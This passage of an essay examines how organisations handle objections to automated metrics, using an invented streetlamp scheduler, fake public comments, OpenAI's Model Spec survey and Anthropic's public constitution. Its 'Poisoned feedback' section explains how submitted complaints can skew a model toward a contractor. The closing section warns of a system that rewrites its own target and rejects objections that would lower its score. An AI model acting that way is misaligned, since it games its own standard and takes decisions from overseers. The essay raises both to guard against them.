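Any of these methods will make mistakes, and their effect depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose the city receives 10,000 objections, of which 500 are fabricated. A detector catches 90% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- 90% of 500 is 450 fabricated objections flagged.
- 5% of 9,500 is 475 genuine objections flagged.

The detector flags 925 complaints, of which 475 are genuine and 450 are fake. If the city deleted them all, it would lose more genuine complaints than fakes, and 50 fakes would remain.

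If the same detector were run on the net neutrality comments, of which 18 million were fake and 4 million genuine, it would flag 16.2 million fakes and only 200,000 genuine comments, so about 99% of its flags would be right. But it would also miss 1.8 million fakes, which would make up nearly a third of the remaining comments. A detector's flags are therefore least reliable on an ordinary docket with few fakes, and even a good detector would leave too many fakes in a badly flooded docket for the remaining comments to be safely counted.

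A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 925 flagged objections, another detector with the same error rates would flag 405 of the fakes and about 24 of the genuine objections, so 94% of its flags would be right. But the errors are often related. A text test and an address test would both flag a tenants' group that shares a template and a laptop. If its members were the only people who knew about the missing lifts, the city could lose that reason entirely while reporting an overall error rate of 5%.

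A flag is a good reason to phone someone or to leave a letter out of a count until somebody has checked it, but not to leave the letter unread.

### Whether AI wrote it

Software that recognises AI-written text, which many organisations would like to have, would be a poor way to detect fabricated objections even if it worked perfectly. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,500 genuine objectors used a chatbot to help them write, and that a chatbot wrote 300 of the 500 fabricated letters. Perfect software would flag 3,300 letters, of which 91% would be genuine, and it would not flag the 200 fabricated letters that a person had written or copied.

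People who have trouble writing a formal letter, such as those who speak English as a second language, may be among those who gain most from AI help. In the Southern California case, CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI for the campaign. Even if that is true, the three people who had never heard of the letters sent in their names have the same grievance. The dispute is about whether people consented, and analyzing the prose cannot determine that.

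British freedom of information law offers a more sensible test. Public bodies may refuse vexatious requests, and Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that, under the regulator's guidance, they should consider a request's burden, motive and value. The test focuses on these rather than on how somebody produced the request. A 4,000-page letter is a burden and a short, accurate one is useful, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

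AI makes a polished, specific letter an unreliable sign of effort. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing website. Applicants who used AI were 51% more likely to get a callback, but the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51%. Employers turned to applicants' past work instead. A city that reads complaints may similarly have to look for details it can check, such as a job number or the time a crew left.

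### Judging reasons instead of volume

The main defence is to give less weight to the number of objections. If the city treats 10,000 copies of a letter as one reason, the organiser gains nothing from the extra copies. The EPA's practice of posting one representative letter works roughly like this.

RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of democracy, recommends bridging rules for the same purpose. It argues that a campaign would have to fake diversity instead of quantity. The rule that Polis uses shows both the strength and the weakness of this idea. In the earlier example, a new scheduler setting scored 0.08 because 90 residents liked it and all ten in the other group opposed it. Adding 10,000 fake supporters to the larger group would leave the score at 0.08. But 40 fake residents who joined the smaller group, by voting as its members do on everything except the new setting,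 would raise it to

91/92 × 41/52 = 0.78.

RadicalxChange expects checks on where submissions come from to catch this. Faking 40 consistent people takes more work than copying a letter 10,000 times, though perhaps not much more with a language model. Forty accounts are also easier to hide than 10,000. An organised group could similarly trigger the over-representation test by sending enough complaints from one district.

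Judging reasons directly avoids the problem of counting, but a single plausible false reason can waste an inspector's evening. Suppose the lift-truck firm writes that crews also leave lamps dark on certain streets, when in fact they fixed every lamp there. Its letter includes real street names and job numbers. No one could tell from the letter that the claim is false, and the firm could invent more detail if asked, so someone has to go and check the lamps.

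A flood of different false reasons would be worse. If the city can investigate 200 claims a year and receives 1,000, of which 20 describe real faults, choosing at random would find about four of them. Simple checks can improve those odds. Software can reject a letter if its job number doesn't exist, or if it describes a visit on a day when the records show no crew on that street. A person should review these rejections, because the mistake is sometimes in the city's records.

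The city can't check some reasons by inspection. "I'm afraid to walk home" may be true of one resident or of 5,000, and the city needs to know how many when it weighs safe streets against quicker repairs elsewhere. It could survey a random sample of households from its own address list. A campaign can't add its supporters to that sample, however many letters it sends.

Evidence of a campaign also shouldn't count against the reason, which may still be true. The lift-truck firm has an obvious interest in dark lamps, for example, but the lamps really are dark. If the city dropped every claim that had attracted fake letters, an opponent could get rid of a claim by sending obvious fakes in support of it.

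### Poisoned feedback

False objections can do more lasting damage if an organisation trains a model on them. Feedback poisoning means submitting feedback to change what a model learns. For example, a person who wants the city's chatbot to recommend a particular contractor might submit complaints about its answers.

An auditor who finds fake complaints in a tally can subtract them and recount. Removing the influence of bad feedback from a trained model is harder, and may mean going back to an earlier version and retraining it without that feedback. A narrow effect could also escape notice, because a model can perform as well as before on general tests while giving worse answers about one contractor.

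The sensible precautions are mostly record-keeping. The city can store each message with its source, check each batch before training on it, limit how much any one account or group of linked accounts can change the model, and keep the previous version. It should also test the new model on the subjects the feedback covered. These precautions disadvantage minorities. A limit on any single group's influence also limits ten residents who all complain about the same lamps, and software that discards unusual feedback would probably discard theirs.

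### The cost of keeping fakes out

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments responded to 14 of the 84 surges they studied by adding friction, such as fees, identity checks, limits on submissions and blocked internet addresses. Friction is quick to introduce and has worked in the past. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. But friction most deters poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, and in many places charging people to apply for welfare is illegal.

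Another problem with a fee is that it would suppress honest complaints along with crude campaigns, but not more careful campaigns. At $5 a comment, the broadband industry's 8.5 million fakes would have cost $42.5 million more, which might well have stopped them. But forty fake letters with a plausible reason would cost only $200. A company could easily pay that, while a resident who is short of money might decide that $5 is too much to pay to report a lamp that the city should have fixed anyway.

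Identity checks are better targeted because a government login makes it hard to invent people and harder to submit under someone else's name. It also lets the city limit each person to one submission per subject. Over 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though its quality varies widely. Other systems try to provide proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a single real person, ideally without revealing which one. Neither approach shows whether the person believes the letter or was paid to send it. Limiting the number of submissions also doesn't limit their length, so someone could still file a 4,000-page complaint.

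Identity checks also exclude people with real complaints. Someone without papers or a smartphone may be unable to pass one, and a tenant complaining about a landlord or a claimant complaining about the welfare office may not want to give a name. New York neighbourhoods already differed by a factor of up to three in how quickly they reported problems, and identity checks could widen such gaps. Suppose two groups of 100 people live with the same fault, and 60 people in one group would complain but only 20 in the other. If an identity check deters a tenth of the first group's complainants and half of the second's, 54 and 10 people still complain, and the ratio between the groups rises from three to one to more than five to one.

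A milder option is to require organisers, but not individuals, to identify themselves. New York's attorney general recommended holding advocacy groups and their contractors responsible for the comments they submit for other people, and requiring proof of consent. A reader replying to Marcum and Haddad's July post suggested letting organisations with a tax number upload their supporters' comments in bulk. In an audit of large submissions from 2005 to 2020, that reader had found inflated numbers only from groups that weren't legitimate organisations. Established organisations would risk their reputations by inflating their numbers. Bulk uploads would also spare officials from sorting thousands of separate copies, but they wouldn't stop a campaign that poses as unconnected individuals.

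The city can also ask for identity only when it needs to count people. A resident who wants to be counted among the 5,000 who are afraid to walk home should have to show that she is a resident and hasn't already answered. If she reports that a particular lamp is dark when the job is marked complete in the city's records, an inspector can check the lamp without knowing her name.

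## Testing an objection and revising the metric

An inspector who finds the resident's lamp dark has confirmed one complaint, but she hasn't shown that the scheduler's metric is wrong. Before the city changes the metric, someone has to turn the complaint into a claim about the metric, work out what the city would see if the claim were true, and check for it.

### Working out what to look for

The engineer might conclude from the resident's letter that crews without lifts often close jobs on tall lamps they haven't fixed, and that the scheduler scores better when they do. The resident claimed neither. This is the engineer's own theory, so it is up to her to test it.

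If missing lifts are the cause, tall lamps should be dark far more often after visits without a lift than after visits with one. If the crews are lazy or the city bought a batch of bad bulbs, the two rates should be about the same. Before anyone visits a lamp, she should write down the difference she expects and the result that would change her mind.

As a quick first check, she can use the repair records to count the lamps that residents reported again within a month of a job's closing. But residents who have given up don't report anything, so a low count wouldn't show that the lamps had been fixed. A better test is to revisit a sample of closed jobs after dark. Suppose she randomly picks 100 jobs in which a crew went to a tall lamp without a lift and 100 in which the crew had one. An inspector visits each lamp within a week of the job's closing and finds 62 dark lamps in the first group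 and 6 in the second. Some of those six may have been repaired and then failed again, so she needs the second group for comparison.

With a sample of 100, the true share of dark lamps after visits without a lift is probably between 52% and 71%, so luck can't explain the gap. Even if the inspector had found no dark lamps among the 100, as many as 3% of such jobs could still have been false closures.

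*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an accurate record may not support the claim people base on it. Its example is driverless cars in California, where companies testing them had to report how often the automated driving disengaged. A company could look safer than its rivals by testing on easier roads. The paper recommends an "evaluation contract", which states in advance what is being measured, how many opportunities there were for it to happen, under what conditions, how the data were produced and what comparison is being made. The city's "closed" status would not meet these requirements, and a count of 62 dark lamps would mean little without the number of lamps the inspector visited.

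### Rescoring the repairs

The visits show that crews close jobs falsely, but they don't show that a different metric would get lamps working sooner. To find out, the engineer can score the alternatives under both metrics. Suppose a crew without a lift can come on day 2 and fix the 38% of tall lamps whose fault is in the box at the foot of the pole. Residents whose lamps stay dark report them again, and a lift arrives on day 20. The lift would come on day 8 if the city booked it at the start, or on day 10 if the city booked it as soon as the quick visit failed. The table ignores the few lift visits that fail.

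| How the city handles a tall lamp | Days until closed | Days until the lamp works | Lift visits per 100 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the nearest crew and close the job | 2 | 13.2 | 62 |
| Wait for the lift | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Send the nearest crew, and keep the job open and book a lift if the lamp is still dark | 7.0 | 7.0 | 62 |

The 13.2 days come from 0.38 × 2 + 0.62 × 20, and the 7.0 days from 0.38 × 2 + 0.62 × 10. The first method ranks best under the old metric and worst under the new one. The resident's remedy, sending a lift straight away, comes second under the new metric, so she was right about the fault but only roughly right about how to fix it. This is probably common among people with no experience of running a repair depot.

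These figures depend on past decisions that the scheduler didn't make at random. If it had saved the lift for the most badly damaged lamps, lift visits would look less effective than they are. Nobody has tried the third method, so its 10-day figure is a guess. The city could deal with both problems by running a month-long trial that assigns each lamp a method at random.

### Keeping, changing or withdrawing the system

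If the inspector had found nearly all the lamps lit, the city could have kept the metric and told the resident what it had checked. If a fault is dangerous, the city should withdraw the scheduler first and finish the tests later, much as OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o within days. This precaution is easy to take while the old way of working still exists, but hard once the city has dismissed its dispatchers.

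For the dark lamps, a new metric is probably enough. The city could measure "days until the lamp works" by texting the person who reported the lamp and inspecting one closed job in twenty after dark. The new metric will also have gaps. For instance, crews might fit cheap bulbs that fail after two weeks, and the scheduler would count those repairs as successes. The engineer should therefore repeat the visits after a few months and keep reading the letters.

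### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has tried to use people's written reasons to revise a target, the Model Spec, which is a document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so it serves partly as a metric. Changing it can alter what counts as a good answer for everyone.

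OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. They all had to read English but could write in their native languages. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right response. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored the researchers' criteria and added their own.

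The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these gaps into proposals in two ways:

- A language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the automated rankings closer to people's.
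- A researcher read the responses and suggested changes. A language model then checked whether people's written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading everything by hand would be impractical with many more participants.

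OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, which make the wording fit an existing principle, from changes to the principles themselves, and said that it was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the work, gives an example of an accepted change. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording clarified that this covers any subject, including a particular politician or party, as long as the content is for a broad audience and doesn't exploit anyone's individual characteristics.

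Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal. It worried about political targeting on a huge scale and said erotica needed more research and product work.

The new political wording appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27. Under that version, a model may write a speech in favour of a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It also shouldn't write erotica by default, although OpenAI was exploring ways to let adults have it. And it should respond to indirect expressions of suicidal intent. This matches what the researcher had noticed, but OpenAI had other reasons to strengthen its guidance on mental health.

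There are few later references to the survey. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit it with several improvements in the September 12, 2025 update, but the notes for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention it. In March 2026 the company said that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI reversed the earlier changes wholesale.

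This is evidence that a developer can collect reasons and change a target because of them. It resembles an opinion poll more than the test with the lamps, though. The automated method kept a change if it increased agreement with the participants, which shows that the change was popular with them, not that it would improve anyone's life. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. And OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

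The participants were judging answers that OpenAI had selected, not reporting harm they had suffered, which makes it harder for them to reveal a missing feature. This also helps to explain the refusals, because someone who reads one persuasive letter has no reason to think about the effect of ten million. OpenAI was right to consider that effect, even if it is awkward that the company was judging objections to its own rules. The survey followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI described in February 2025 and which had informed some earlier changes.

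### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2023. It trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model uses to judge answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's through Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements with wide support across the opinion groups and turned them into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

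They then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This comparison is useful because it measured how the revised target affected a model, which OpenAI's survey did not do. But people were proposing rules from scratch, so few were objecting to something a model had done, and they could vote on a statement without giving a reason.

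The project had little effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer one. Its staff wrote the new version with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and did not repeat the public process.

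### Legal duties to answer

OpenAI and Anthropic could have ignored everything they heard, but American federal agencies have less freedom when they make regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider the comments they receive, and the courts have held that they must respond to the significant ones. An appeals court explained in 1977 that a comment is significant if, were it true, it would call for a change in the proposed rule. A million copies of "I oppose this" may fail a standard that a single letter can meet. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former federal officials, points out that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get.

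The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Ohio v. EPA* shows that this duty can apply to a calculation. The Environmental Protection Agency had set pollution limits for 23 states after working out which measures would be cost-effective across all of them. Commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and courts then put the plan on hold in about half of the states. The justices voted five to four to pause the rest of the plan because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. The dissenters doubted that any commenter had raised the point specifically enough. The majority didn't find that the limits were wrong, so an agency can satisfy this duty by explaining its metric well, without changing it.

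Answering comments is also becoming more work. Marcum and Paine count an average of 46,000 published comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The duty to answer applies only when an agency makes a rule through this procedure, and many of the scoring formulas that agencies use never go through it.

European law gives individuals more rights, most of which concern a single decision. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required most online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. People have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. If they lose, they can go to an outside dispute body, whose decision isn't binding. These rights may get a post restored, but the platform can keep the rule that removed it. The largest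 platforms have a separate duty to assess and reduce the risks of their systems, including the design of their recommenders. This duty covers the metric itself, but one user's complaint doesn't trigger it.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority that somebody has broken the Act. The authority can order changes to a system or its withdrawal, so a complaint could in principle affect more than one case. However, a bad metric isn't necessarily illegal. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain important decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system, such as one used to assess welfare claims.

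The original timetable brought both articles into force on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on such high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. Without those rules, Article 86's scope is less clear. Article 86 probably wouldn't help a resident with a dark lamp in any case. A repair scheduler is unlikely to count as high-risk, and an explanation of why no lift came wouldn't oblige the city to change how it counts closed jobs.

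### Complaints settled one at a time

A right to complain may do little for the next person if nobody compares the complaints. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the software the city uses, which listed 18 systems in operation. The study focused on Avola, which applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Eight people took part: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

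Complaints about a decision go to the relevant department and then to the caseworker handling the case. According to the city's human rights assessment, Avola shares incident reports with its supplier, but one participant pointed out that these might only be technical logs. The city didn't track error rates. When asked which measures it used, it answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

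The researchers infer that the city may be settling complaints case by case, without combining them in a way that would reveal a repeated error. If so, nobody would ask the supplier to correct it. They didn't observe this, and a study of one tool with eight participants can't show how common it is. But the city had no figures that could rule it out, and a caseworker who corrects one person's benefits has little reason to question the software.

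The register wouldn't have helped an outsider find such an error. It recorded that the city had carried out its risk assessments but not what they found. The assessment mentioned "legal tests" of Avola without describing them, so an ombudsman who wanted to check how the software applied the law would have had little information.

### When the complaint count becomes a target

A city that takes complaints seriously may start to report how many it gets, and a manager may then promise to halve the number. Suppose crews falsely close 1,000 jobs a year and one in ten affected residents writes in, so the city gets 100 letters. The manager could prevent half of the false closures, or she could require a login and a job number so that half of the people who would have written give up. Either change would cut the reported number to about 50, but the second would cost much less.

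This is Goodhart's law applied to the complaints that were supposed to expose a bad metric. Police forces in England and Wales had a similar problem when their performance was judged by recorded crime. In 2014 the national police inspectorate estimated that they were failing to record 19% of the crimes people reported, or more than 800,000 a year. Poor training and supervision explained much of this, but inspectors also heard that pressure to meet targets had affected recording in some forces.

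A low count can also reflect how little an organisation knows. Lin, Guo and colleagues note that companies that must report crashes of automated vehicles to the American road safety regulator differ in how much crash information they can get. If the regulator ranked them by the number of reports, a company with better sensors could rank worse because it detected more crashes. Similarly, a city that made it easier to complain could look worse because it received more complaints.

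Other figures can be abused in similar ways. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how long they typically take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. These figures are useful to outsiders, but a platform that wants to appear accurate can reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals. Staff whose managers judge them on speed may also close a complaint without resolving it, as the crews do with lamps.

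The invented city should judge its repairs by the random visits and use the letters to find out what to look for. It can also use the visits to check the objection channel. Whenever an inspector finds a dark lamp on a closed job, she could ask nearby residents whether they complained and, if not, why not. If the share who complained has fallen from 10% to 5% since the city introduced the login, the manager hasn't earned her bonus.

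### Who should decide that an objection succeeds

An AI system that reads every letter could change its own target within minutes, while a committee might take months. OpenAI has already automated part of this process by having a system generate proposals, which people reviewed. Letting a system change its own target is dangerous because it would then choose the standard for its own success. A scheduler that still aimed for quick closures could find a reason to reject every objection that would lower its score if accepted. OpenAI's 2026 Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. It tells models to point out disagreements, including disagreements with OpenAI's own instructions, but to leave the decision to people.

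The developer or operator is the obvious alternative because it has the records and can change the system. Lin, Guo and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars travelled with only passengers aboard. The company's mileage data allowed a comparison with human drivers that public crash reports could not support. But an operator also has a stake in the answer, as the Australian government did when it expected to collect money from Robodebt.

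An outside body has less to lose by finding a fault. Dutch municipal ombudsmen report to the city council, and the city has to cooperate with their investigations. But ombudsmen may not want to redesign a metric. An ombudsman's researcher told de Troya and colleagues that "our work is more about the human interest" than about systems, and such an office might get one family's benefits restored and consider the matter closed. Courts mostly decide whether a metric is lawful or properly explained, so they may leave a lawful metric in place even if it keeps streets dark.

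The dispute is easier to settle if different people answer different parts of the question. In the invented city, the auditor should choose which closed jobs to revisit from the full list, so that the repair department can't pick only those where it knows the lamps are lit. The engineer is the best person to design the new metric and run the trial. The council should decide whether most residents should wait longer so that a few streets get their lights back, because residents can vote it out. If the council keeps the old metric, it should have to publish its reasons and the auditor's count of dark lamps.
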